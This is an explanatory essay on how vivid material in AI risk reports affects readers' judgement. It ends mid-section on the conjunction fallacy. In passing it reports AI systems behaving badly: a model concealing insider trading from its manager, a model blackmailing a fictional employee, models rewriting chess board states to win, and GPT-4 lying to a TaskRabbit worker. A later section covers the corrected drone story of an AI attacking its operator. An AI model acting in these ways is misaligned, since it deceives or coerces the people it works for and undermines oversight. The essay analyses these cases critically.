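# How vivid examples and emotive imagery affect decision-makers reading AI risk reports

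## Vivid material in AI risk reports and what counts as undue influence

An AI risk report describes the harms or hazards of AI systems for decision-makers. Developers write such reports about their own models, companies file them after an incident, and governments commission them to find out what the technology can do. Many of the people who act on them (legislators, officials, judges, board members and their advisers) are not AI experts. The reports contain test scores and failure rates, and often more vivid material, such as a transcript in which a chatbot lies, the story of a pensioner who lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam, or a picture of a robot.

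Psychologists call material vivid when it is concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that such material sways people's inferences more than abstract information does. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, note that later experiments generally failed to find vivid messages more persuasive. Nobody can say whether a reader has reacted too strongly to an example without first deciding how strong a reaction is justified. Some striking examples are excellent evidence and others are nearly worthless, and the two can look alike in print.

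### Who reads the reports and what they decide

The law requires some of these reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the duties of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must publish a transparency report and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same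 text. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, observe that both laws leave developers wide discretion over the contents of their reports on internal use. So the developer largely chooses which examples an official sees and how much to disclose about their origins.

Legislators have to decide whether to pass a bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy, so an incident summary filed this year may be used to argue for a statute next year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) is written for the same readers but doesn't recommend any policy. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Without that data,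 policymakers could rely on one memorable case instead.

Other readers are deciding on a purchase. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires US federal agencies that want to buy a large language model to ask the vendor for a model, system or data card, a summary document that often lists known risks beside test scores. The memorandum is mainly about political neutrality and truthfulness, but agencies may also use the disclosures to compare offers.

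Board members may have to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing Risk Reports that give its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that if the decision to go ahead rests partly on how little a model adds to existing risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the trust request outside review of the reports. Some readers control budgets. A US commission on AI opened its 2021 report with a computer's victory at Go and went on to recommend heavy spending on chip factories, which Congress approved the following year.

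### Six kinds of vivid material

"Vivid" covers several different things. The examples below are invented, except for the constructed test.

| Kind | What it is | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete wording | Specific, picturable language in place of a general term | "The agent wiped the payroll files of 300 nurses" instead of "the agent took an unauthorised destructive action" |
| Case narrative | An account of one particular event, with people, a sequence and an outcome | An hour-by-hour account of a scheduling agent that cancelled a day's operations while hospital staff tried to stop it |
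| Identifiable victim | A single named or described person who comes to harm | A retired teacher, with her name and photograph, who sent her savings to a caller with her grandson's cloned voice |
| Constructed test | A situation that researchers build to see whether they can bring an AI system to behave in a certain way | A model manages a share portfolio under pressure, receives an insider tip, and must then explain its trade to a manager |
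| Fictional scenario | An imagined course of events, usually in the future | A chapter set in 2031 in which a trading system empties a country's reserves overnight |
| Emotive image | A picture that arouses a quick feeling of good or bad | A metal skull with red eyes on the cover of a report about chatbots |

Vivid material varies a good deal in its value as evidence. Concrete wording helps only where it adds facts. Knowing that the files belonged to 300 nurses helps readers judge severity, but changing "deleted" to "wiped" does not. A case narrative records that a chain of events happened and may be the best available source on how it happened. The teacher's photograph makes her loss easier to feel, but there is still only one known victim. A fictional scenario can set out what would have to happen for a harm to occur, but it contains no observations, so readers need other evidence that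 any of the steps is likely. Bengio and colleagues use scenarios in roughly this way, alongside forecasts, to convey a range of possible outcomes. The skull image usually has no connection with the system under discussion.

Constructed tests are the hardest to classify because they record real model behaviour in invented circumstances. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the share-trading test in the table, in which the model sometimes concealed from its manager that it had acted on the tip. In a better-known test, a model blackmailed a fictional employee. In both, researchers had supplied the motive and the opportunity.

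One passage can belong to several of these kinds at once, and so can the materials in experiments. Smith and Shaffer criticize many earlier studies for varying vividness in questionable ways, such as comparing an audiovisual message with a printed one, and say that most never checked whether participants found the "vivid" version more vivid. Their own first experiment, with 45 students, used a plain health message, which said that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely, and two vivid versions of it. One described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and the other described reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". Readers rated the two as about equally vivid, but those who read about the accidents later recalled an average of 6.5 of the message's arguments, compared with 4.2 in each of the other groups. Smith and Shaffer attribute this to how well the image fit the message.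 But the accident wording is also more frightening and adds information about severity, and they concede that some other difference between the texts might explain the result. An experiment in which a story has more effect than a statistic has the same weakness if the story also introduces an identifiable person, a plot or extra facts about the harm.

### A benchmark: how far should one transcript move a reader?

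Undue influence, in what follows, means a change in judgement that is larger than the evidence in the material supports, or different in kind from it. "Different in kind" covers the reader who learns that a model lied about a share trade and concludes that it could help someone build a weapon. To say what "larger" means requires a standard, and Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, provides one. In its odds form:

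posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the reader gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

In a hypothetical case, a report includes one harmful transcript from an AI system. The system's failure rate is either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and the reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10.

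Suppose first that the transcript came from a single run, picked at random. Such a run fails with probability 0.1 under the higher rate and 0.001 under the lower one, so the likelihood ratio is 100. The odds go from 1:9 to 100:9, and belief in the higher rate rises to about 92%.

Now suppose the testers ran the system 1,000 times and printed the worst result. They were practically certain to find a failure under the higher rate, but they still had about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one under the lower rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 1.6 (1 / 0.63), and belief rises only to about 15%.

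The text is identical in both cases. A reader who ends at 92% has reasoned correctly in the first case but has used a likelihood ratio about 63 times too large in the second.

The reader usually does not know how the authors picked the transcript, and even a small doubt that they drew it at random greatly weakens it as evidence. If the reader thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the authors searched through 1,000 runs, the likelihood ratio drops from 100 to about 3 and belief ends near 25%. The drop is this large because a random run almost never yields a harmful transcript under the lower failure rate, so at that rate a published harmful transcript is much more likely to have come from a search.

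Adding a count of failures and runs can even reverse the direction in which a transcript should shift the reader's estimate. Suppose the report adds that the alarming transcript shows the only failure in 1,000 runs. At the higher rate, about 100 runs would have failed, so the reader should now all but rule that rate out. Together, the transcript and the count are evidence that the system rarely fails.

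How the testers obtained the failure matters as much as how they picked it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies likelihood ratios to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. A procedure that draws out harm 90% of the time from safe and unsafe models alike has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its result carries no information about which kind of model was tested. A high attack success rate means little, however damning it sounds, until someone runs the same attack on a system that everyone regards as acceptable.

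The benchmark is limited because real hazards seldom come down to two neat failure rates, and readers may reasonably hold different priors. Someone who began at 50% should end at about 61% after seeing the worst of 1,000 runs, while the first reader ends at 15%, and neither is making an error. The rule constrains how readers update from their priors. Experimenters can therefore detect undue influence without knowing the right answer, by giving two groups the same facts, presented plainly to one and vividly to the other. If the groups' estimates differ, the difference cannot come from the evidence.

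### What one example can and cannot establish

One sound example can establish that something is possible. Kaur treats possibility as a separate question with its own likelihood ratio. If testers reproduce a harmful output, and their procedure would give a false alarm only 5% of the time, the ratio in favour of "the model can do this" is 20. Finding no such output barely changes the odds, however many prompts the testers tried, because a rare ability would probably not have appeared anyway. An example can also show how a harm happens. An incident narrative that shows which permission someone left open is useful to an engineer even if the incident never happens again.

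A vivid example cannot establish how often the behavior it describes occurs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that a single completed task is good evidence of feasibility but little evidence about rare, severe outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that demonstrating a system can complete a task does not establish when it will attempt the task or whether its deployment would allow the harm to follow. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which researchers set AI models to play against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 tried in 8%. A reader given an account of one such game could not tell from it whether the model did this in 74% of its games or 8%.

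Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remain limited. A committee that hears from three fraud victims has good reason to believe that the fraud exists, but it has learned almost nothing about how many other victims there are.

Even a claim that a behaviour is possible depends on an honest account of the conditions in which it occurred. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 included a widely retold story in which the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues list details that the retellings tended to omit. The researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and also browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself.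 The prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the researcher hinted. The story still shows that the model could produce a plausible lie, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could plan and carry out the hiring.

Summerfield and colleagues compare this with research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people thought she had invented a phrase. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. The anecdotes had described the animals' behaviour accurately, but people had drawn the wrong conclusions from them.

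Some safety researchers would answer that frequency does not matter where the harm could be catastrophic. This is partly right. If a decision-maker had assumed that a system could not do something, one reproduced demonstration should change her mind, and if the harm is large enough, it may be right to act on possibility alone. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an event nobody has replicated may be a quirk of the circumstances, much as one wrong line call does not make a tennis player a cheat. Their reply is stronger against claims about what a model tends to do than against a demonstration that others can repeat. In either case, a regulator choosing between a delayed release and closer monitoring will want to know how often the behaviour occurs.

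### Too little reaction to dull evidence

Readers can also react too little, especially to a table of uneventful results. In the earlier example, the system fails either 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 1,000. If testers report 50 random runs without a failure, the probability a reader assigns to the higher rate should fall from 10% to less than 0.1%. Readers will probably forget those 50 runs, but they are stronger evidence than the randomly drawn transcript was.

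Kaur finds the same pattern in a test the size of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a model's true harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. If none of the 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the odds that the rate is 1% fall by a factor of about 14. If one prompt does, the odds still fall by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would normally produce around five harmful outputs. A reader who saw only that one output would very likely take it as bad news.

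For rare harms, the comparison reverses. If the suspected rate is 1 in 10,000, Kaur calculates that one observed failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as 520 trials without a failure, since so few trials would probably miss the problem. With 520 trials, the two provide equal evidence at a rate of about 1.3 in 1,000. The instinct to give more weight to a striking failure than to a long clean record is therefore sound for rare catastrophes but wrong for common faults. This assumes that trials are roughly independent and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart. Kaur calculated the strength of the evidence and did not measure how people respond to it.

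Dull evidence can also point towards danger. If a widely used product's failure rate rises from 1% to 3% between two versions, that may matter more than any single transcript, even though it fills only one cell of a table.

### A change in attention is not a change in belief

A board member who reads the worst of 1,000 transcripts might raise her estimate from 10% to 15% and put the matter at the top of the next agenda. That may be reasonable, because priority depends not only on probability but also on how bad the harm would be, whether anything can be done, and how much effort it takes to find out. Here it takes little effort. Fifty new runs, picked at random, would show no failures about 95% of the time under the lower failure rate and about 0.5% of the time under the higher one. An example that prompts someone to order those runs is useful, even if it is poor evidence about the rate.

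Experiments that measure only whether people are "more concerned" cannot separate these effects. Attention does not reliably lead to persuasion either. Smith and Shaffer describe a 1993 study by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly in which people were free to attend to whatever they liked. The researchers expected the vivid message to persuade them, but it was less persuasive than the plain one. Smith and Shaffer suspect that the images drew attention away from the arguments. The message was that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, but the vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs", which might have made people want to be warned.

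Attention is also scarce, so an event that attracts it can change policy even when people's beliefs about risk hardly change. Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, describes an example that began with a March 2016 Go match, when more than 200 million people watched the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, called AlphaGo's victories the country's "Sputnik moment" and suggested that they influenced the plan's timing and ambition. The American commission's 2021 report cited the shock of the Go match in its opening pages, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 included $52 billion in subsidies for chip-making.

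The match showed that a certain combination of neural networks and search could master Go, but it provided very little evidence about the balance of power between two countries. Boine argues that the story around the match drove what governments did next more than any sober assessment of the technology did. The order of events fits that reading but cannot prove it. The United States depended on Taiwan for its most advanced chips, which gave the commission a separate and undramatic reason to recommend the spending.

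## How stories stay in memory and survive correction

Few decision-makers act on an AI risk report the day they read it. A legislator who reads an incident summary in March may vote in May, based on what she still remembers. Stories tend to hold readers' attention a little longer than numbers and to leave more distinctive memories, so readers recall them more easily when the subject comes up again. A false story can keep some of its effect even on readers who know it is false. Economists have recently tested these effects in experiments, though with product reviews and imaginary companies instead of AI.

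### The availability heuristic

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people heard a list containing famous names of one sex and a slightly larger number of less famous names of the other. Most listeners thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous, and those names were also easier to recall. The shortcut often works because common things tend to come to mind easily. It fails when something other than frequency, such as fame or press coverage, makes examples memorable.

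In 1986, Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis questioned whether availability explains the influence of vivid material. They asked mock jurors whether a mother was fit to keep custody of her son, and added colourful but irrelevant details, such as the boy's Darth Vader toothbrush, to the arguments on one side. The details affected both what the jurors remembered and how they judged the mother, but Shedler and Manis found little sign that the change in memory had caused the change in judgement.

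Later theories kept the link between recall and probability but allowed memories to compete. *Memory and Representativeness* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model in which people judge a hypothesis more probable when they easily recall instances of it, and other memories can interfere with that recall. One way to isolate the role of memory is to measure the same person's judgement immediately and again after a delay. If the person has learned nothing new in between, memory must account for the change.

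### What one day does to a story and a statistic

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) took this approach in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*. Their main experiment, which they had described in a 2022 working paper of the same title, had just under 1,000 online participants. Each participant considered three invented products and guessed the probability that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. Without further information, the best guess was 50%.

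For one product, participants saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they saw a single review with a story, such as one about Justin, whose sushi rolls fell apart on the plate while a rude waiter ignored him. For the third, they saw nothing. They answered immediately and again the next day, and could win $30 for accuracy. They knew in advance that the information would still matter the next day.

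| | Shift in belief at once | Shift after one day | Share of the effect lost | Recalled the type and direction of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 73% | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 32% | 61% |

The first reactions were about right. By Bayes' rule, the statistics justified an average shift of 22.0 points, and the single reviews justified 18.7 points, counting only the rating and not the description. The imbalance appeared a day later, when one person's review of a bad dinner had more than twice the effect of a summary of many reviews.

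Attention seems to explain little of this. Participants spent a median of 42 seconds on a story and 32 on a statistic, but those who spent longer did not retain noticeably more of the effect. The main cause was complete forgetting. When participants could not recall what kind of information they had seen or which way it pointed, their estimates returned almost to 50%. When they could, statistics kept nearly as much of their effect as stories did. Patient Safety Learning's *Stories, statistics, and memory* (2024), a summary of the published article, also attributes the gap mainly to failed retrieval. A reader who forgets a failure rate may therefore estimate the risk as if she had never seen it.

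### Similarity and interference

Why is a number harder to retrieve? Graeber and colleagues tested two forces. Cue similarity is how closely a memory resembles the question or situation that prompts the search. Interference is competition from other memories that also resemble the prompt. In simplified form, their model comes down to a fraction:

chance of retrieving the right memory = its similarity to the prompt ÷ the total similarity of all memories to the prompt

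Suppose a relevant memory has a similarity of 0.8 to the prompt and four competitors. If each competitor has a similarity of 0.6, the chance of retrieving the right memory is 0.8 ÷ 3.2, or 25%. If each has a similarity of 0.1, the chance is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 67%. These values are illustrative, but they show why distinctive detail helps. A story about sushi and a story about a broken bicycle are harder to confuse than the figures 73% and 82%.

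The experiments on interference fit the model well. When participants considered only one product, stories and statistics faded at nearly the same rate. The gap widened with three products and again with six, because people increasingly forgot the statistic while their recall of the story held up. Participants learned nothing about the extra products added between the three-product and six-product versions.

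Stories lose their advantage when they resemble each other. In another experiment, participants read about a café, a restaurant and a bar. When the three stories covered different subjects, 47% later recalled the type and direction of the bar review. When all three described the interior, only 37% did, and the review's effect on beliefs after a day was 1.3 points instead of 4.4.

The published article by Graeber and colleagues reports that people recall a story better when its content resembles the prompt. The evidence in their earlier working paper was less clear. When they replaced the bar review with an experience unrelated to bars, recall fell from 47% to 40%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

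Statistics can gain some of this advantage when people imagine an example to go with them. The researchers asked some participants to imagine and write down a typical review to match the bare information they had received. The exercise gave them no new facts, but the share who recalled the information a day later rose from 33% to 43%.

By the same logic, a failure rate in a table of forty should be harder to recall because the other thirty-nine are so similar. A hearing on AI fraud would also bring a fraud victim's story to mind more readily than a percentage, because the story has more in common with the hearing. But if a report contained a dozen nearly identical accounts of agents deleting files, readers would probably be unable to tell them apart. In a column that the Japanese research institute RIETI republished, the three economists conclude that statistics work best when people receive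 them shortly before acting, and that stories work better when there is a delay.

### Stories that readers know to be irrelevant

The stories in those experiments were relevant to the question. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested what remains of a story's effect after people learn that the story is irrelevant to the question.

Their 1,500 online participants each judged four hypothetical companies. Analysts had rated each company good or bad, and participants estimated the percentage of good ratings. Every percentage was equally likely at the outset, so the best starting guess was again 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's recommendation for each company. Only two of the four recommendations came with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the exceptional calibre of the company's leaders.

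The researchers also warned participants that there was a 50% chance that the recommendation was about a different company. Participants gave one estimate before they found out whether it was and another afterward. If it was about a different company, the correct final estimate was 50%, with or without the paragraph of reasons. This makes it an unusually clean test of undue influence, because nobody has to decide how much evidence the story contained.

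After an irrelevant bare recommendation, participants' final estimates were still about 1 point away from 50% in the direction of the recommendation. After an irrelevant story, the estimates were 4.2 points away. In terms of Bayes' rule, participants treated the story as if it had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, when the correct ratio was 1.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Participants had to answer six comprehension questions correctly, and the result hardly changed among the 85% who did so on the first attempt. In a follow-up experiment, participants had to confirm that they had read the notice of irrelevance, and the gap between stories and bare recommendations was 4.4 points. In another, they knew that the recommendation was irrelevant before they saw it, and the gap was still about 3 points.

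Half of the participants in the main experiment read the recommendations, and half watched an AI-generated analyst speak the same words. The remaining shift after a story was 3.3 points for text and 5.2 for video. Part of that difference also appeared when recommendations came without a story, and the extra effect of a story was not reliably larger on video.

### How a correction can miss part of the effect

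Musolff and colleagues propose that these results arise because a story prompts mental simulation. A reader who hears about a company's brilliant managers pictures such a company and is reminded of other well-run companies. Her starting belief rises before she has consciously weighed the recommendation.

Suppose her starting belief drifts from 50% to 54% in this way. She then knowingly adds 8 points for the analyst's good rating, which might be relevant, and arrives at 62%. When she learns that the analyst meant another company, she takes those 8 points off and returns to 54%. She has made the correction properly, but the story had already moved her starting point. In the model she can't go back to 50%, because the new starting belief has overwritten the old one.

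The follow-up in which participants knew from the start that the recommendation was irrelevant supports this account, since they had no reason to update on it but the story still influenced them. Another experiment provides more direct evidence of simulation. Participants rated how vividly they could imagine the company, averaging 3.7 out of 7 after an irrelevant story and 3.0 after an irrelevant bare recommendation. They also recorded their general impressions of the company aloud. When software analysed the sound of their voices, the difference in tone between positive and negative cases was about twice as large after stories as after bare recommendations.

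If the model is right, a story without praise or criticism should also have less effect. The researchers tested this with descriptions that mentioned the company's industry, offices and clients but did not evaluate them. The gap between stories and bare recommendations fell to 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But the gap for the original stories, also in text, was only 2.4 points, and both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could be due to chance. Neutral wording is therefore a plausible remedy, but it is too early to say that it removes the effect.

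People still remember neutrally worded stories better than statistics. In the earlier memory experiment, 49% of participants recalled the type and direction of a review with a neutral story, compared with 61% for a consistently positive or negative story and 27% for a statistic. It may therefore be possible to write an incident account that readers remember but that biases them less if it later proves wrong.

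People were also more confident after irrelevant stories than after irrelevant bare recommendations, with average ratings of 41.6 and 37.6 out of 100. Those whose answers were furthest from 50% tended to be the most confident, and this pattern was stronger for stories.

Two of the follow-ups ended by asking participants whether they had used the irrelevant story. Most of the effect came from people who said they had, so knowing about the influence did not let them remove it. Those who denied it still moved by about 1 point. Musolff and colleagues suggest that stories may work partly without people's awareness, but the evidence is thin because the gap between stories and bare recommendations was only marginally significant among people who denied any influence.

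All these effects are small, and they come from online participants with no stake in the hypothetical companies beyond a possible bonus. The researchers point out that their stories were short and generic, so a story about a real event might have a larger effect. But officials often have advisers, prior knowledge and time to check, any of which might reduce that effect. In *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), a summary from the researchers' institute, ECONtribute, Zimmermann argues that fact-checking alone is not enough and that equally emotional true stories could help, but the experiments did not test such stories.

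Neither set of experiments measured what people believe weeks after a correction. Graeber and colleagues waited a day but did not retract anything, while Musolff and colleagues told people that the information was irrelevant but measured their beliefs in the same sitting. The effect could grow over time if people remember a distinctive story and forget the brief notice that withdrew it.

### The drone that attacked its operator

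One story about a military drone was corrected only after it had spread. On May 23 and 24, 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society held a summit in London with more than 200 delegates (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*). Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of the speakers.

The software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the original summary of Hamilton's talk on his blog. In that summary, a drone in a simulated test was assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so when the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator. Business Insider quoted Hamilton as saying, "It killed the operator because that person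 was keeping it from accomplishing its objective." PolitiFact recounts in *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* that after further training taught the drone not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

No such test had taken place. An Air Force spokesperson said the account was a hypothetical thought experiment and Hamilton's remarks had probably been taken out of context, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). On June 2 the Society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", Full Fact reports in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The thought experiment had come from outside the military.

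Hamilton withdrew his claim that the test had happened but still defended the lesson he drew from it. He told the Society that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* quotes him as saying that the example still illustrated real challenges.

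Hamilton first presented the story as a constructed test, but the June 2 correction reclassified it as a fictional scenario. The correction did not affect the logic of the argument that a badly chosen objective could turn a system against its operator, but it removed the test result that had seemed to support it.

The original version continued to circulate after the correction, and PolitiFact was still rebutting Instagram posts that presented the simulation as real in the days that followed. The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* now includes the Society's correction as an update, but its web address still describes a test. Business Insider's page also has a correction and an address that repeats the false claim, so someone who sees only either link gets the story without the correction.

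The drone story has the features that mattered in the experiments. It is distinctive and strongly negative, and a debate on autonomous weapons would be an excellent cue for it. A lasting effect is therefore plausible, but the story's continued circulation is not evidence that people who read the correction still believed the test was real. Hamilton's correction also told readers that the outcome was plausible, so a reader who worries about such drones today may simply agree with him. To detect undue influence, researchers would have to compare people who first read the story as a real test and then saw the correction with people who knew from the start that it was a thought experiment.

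## How emotion and detail change judgements of probability

The Air Force denied that any test had taken place, so the story of the drone that attacked its operator described only a fictional scenario. But it was still frightening, and it described a specific sequence of events. Either quality can change how readers judge a risk, even if they remember the facts correctly. Fear can make a 1% chance and a 10% chance of harm feel alike. A specific sequence of events can make a story more convincing, even though each added event makes the whole story less likely.

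### Feeling as a shortcut

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues use the term "affect heuristic" for judging how risky or useful something is from a quick good or bad feeling about it. The shortcut saves effort, but it can skew judgements. The riskier people think a technology is, the less useful they tend to think it is, even though technologies that people keep using despite high risks usually have large benefits, or people would give them up.

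In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested whether feelings could explain this. They gave students information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, then asked them to judge the other. Students who read that the risks were high tended to rate the benefits lower, although they had learned nothing new about the benefits. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) reports two larger studies that again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit, across three technologies. The result fits the affect heuristic, but participants might also have reasoned that a dangerous technology is probably badly designed.

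If the same thing happens with AI risk reports, an official who reads an alarming transcript may come to think the system is less useful, although the transcript has no bearing on its usefulness. Even a small change of this kind would be undue influence.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that the emotions people feel at the moment of decision have their own influence on the choice and often override considered estimates. Most theories of choice assume instead that people estimate how good or bad each outcome is and how likely it is, then combine the two. People's emotions about a risk depend heavily on how clearly they can picture the outcome, and a mental picture of a plane crash looks the same whether the chance of a crash is one in a thousand or one in a million. So a board member could correctly state that a risk is 1% and still act as if it were much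 higher.

In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the extreme case "probability neglect". In a small experiment, he asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some read a plain description of the cancer and others a gruesome one. In both groups, students would pay more on average to remove the higher risk, but much less than ten times more, and the increase was proportionally smaller among those who read the gruesome description.

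### What people would pay to avoid an electric shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested the idea with outcomes that differ in emotional force. In one experiment, participants imagined facing either a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They then stated the most they would pay to avoid it. The median answers were:

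| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay $18 to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20, which is close to the expected loss of $19.80. They would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing it, five times the expected loss of 20 cents. The probability made much less difference to what they would pay to avoid the shock. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of it, seven times as much as for the money, but less than one and a half times that $7 to avoid a 99% chance. They did not simply find the shock worse than losing $20, because at 99% they would pay more to avoid losing the money.

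Economists describe such patterns with a probability-weighting curve, which turns a stated probability into the weight it has in a decision. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a widely used version in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and γ (gamma) sets the shape of the curve. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values make the curve steep near 0% and 100% and flat in between. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses of money. The last column uses an illustrative value of 0.4 for a dreadful outcome.

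| Stated probability | Weight if γ = 1 | Weight if γ = 0.69 | Weight if γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 19% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 70% |

A 10% chance is ten times as large as a 1% chance, but people react only about four times as strongly to it when the outcome is money, and less than twice as strongly when the outcome is dreadful. Most of the reaction comes from the change from impossible to possible, and going from 1% to 10% adds comparatively little. The answers about the shock varied even less, with the lower answer ($7) at 70% of the higher one ($10).

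The flat curve could also distort the choice between safety measures. Suppose one measure cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 1%, and another cuts it from 1% to zero. The first prevents nine times as much expected harm. But with γ at 0.4, it lowers the weight given to the disaster by only about 8 points, while the second lowers it by 11. A frightened committee might therefore pay more to eliminate a small risk than to reduce a larger one by much more.

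People may reasonably pay extra to avoid something they dread, because dread is itself unpleasant and paying relieves it. This reason is weaker for an official spending public money, unless the public shares the dread.

Later tests give reason to doubt that emotion flattens the curve. In another experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee offered 40 people an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% preferred the kiss, but when the chance of getting it was only 1%, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*. They found that 51% preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction.

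Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, which is more relevant to frightening reports. *A shocking experiment* (2007) tested a similar situation by having participants choose between lotteries in which they could receive real electric shocks. Participants gave disproportionate weight to small probabilities, but their weighting of probabilities was similar to that estimated in earlier studies of monetary losses. Other researchers have found marked differences between choices about medical treatments and choices about money, so it remains unclear whether emotion changes how people weigh probabilities. The safer conclusion is that people tend to give small probabilities of harm too much weight, and that strong emotion may sometimes make this worse.

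Emotion may also make people less sensitive to the size of a harm. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish between valuing something by calculation and valuing it by feeling. In one experiment, people offered more money to save four pandas than to save one when dots represented the animals, but about the same amount for either number when they saw pictures. This may partly explain why one identifiable victim can affect readers as strongly as a large number of victims.

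### Why added detail can make a story more convincing

Emotion mostly changes how much a probability matters to someone, while detail can change their estimate of it. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described an imaginary woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

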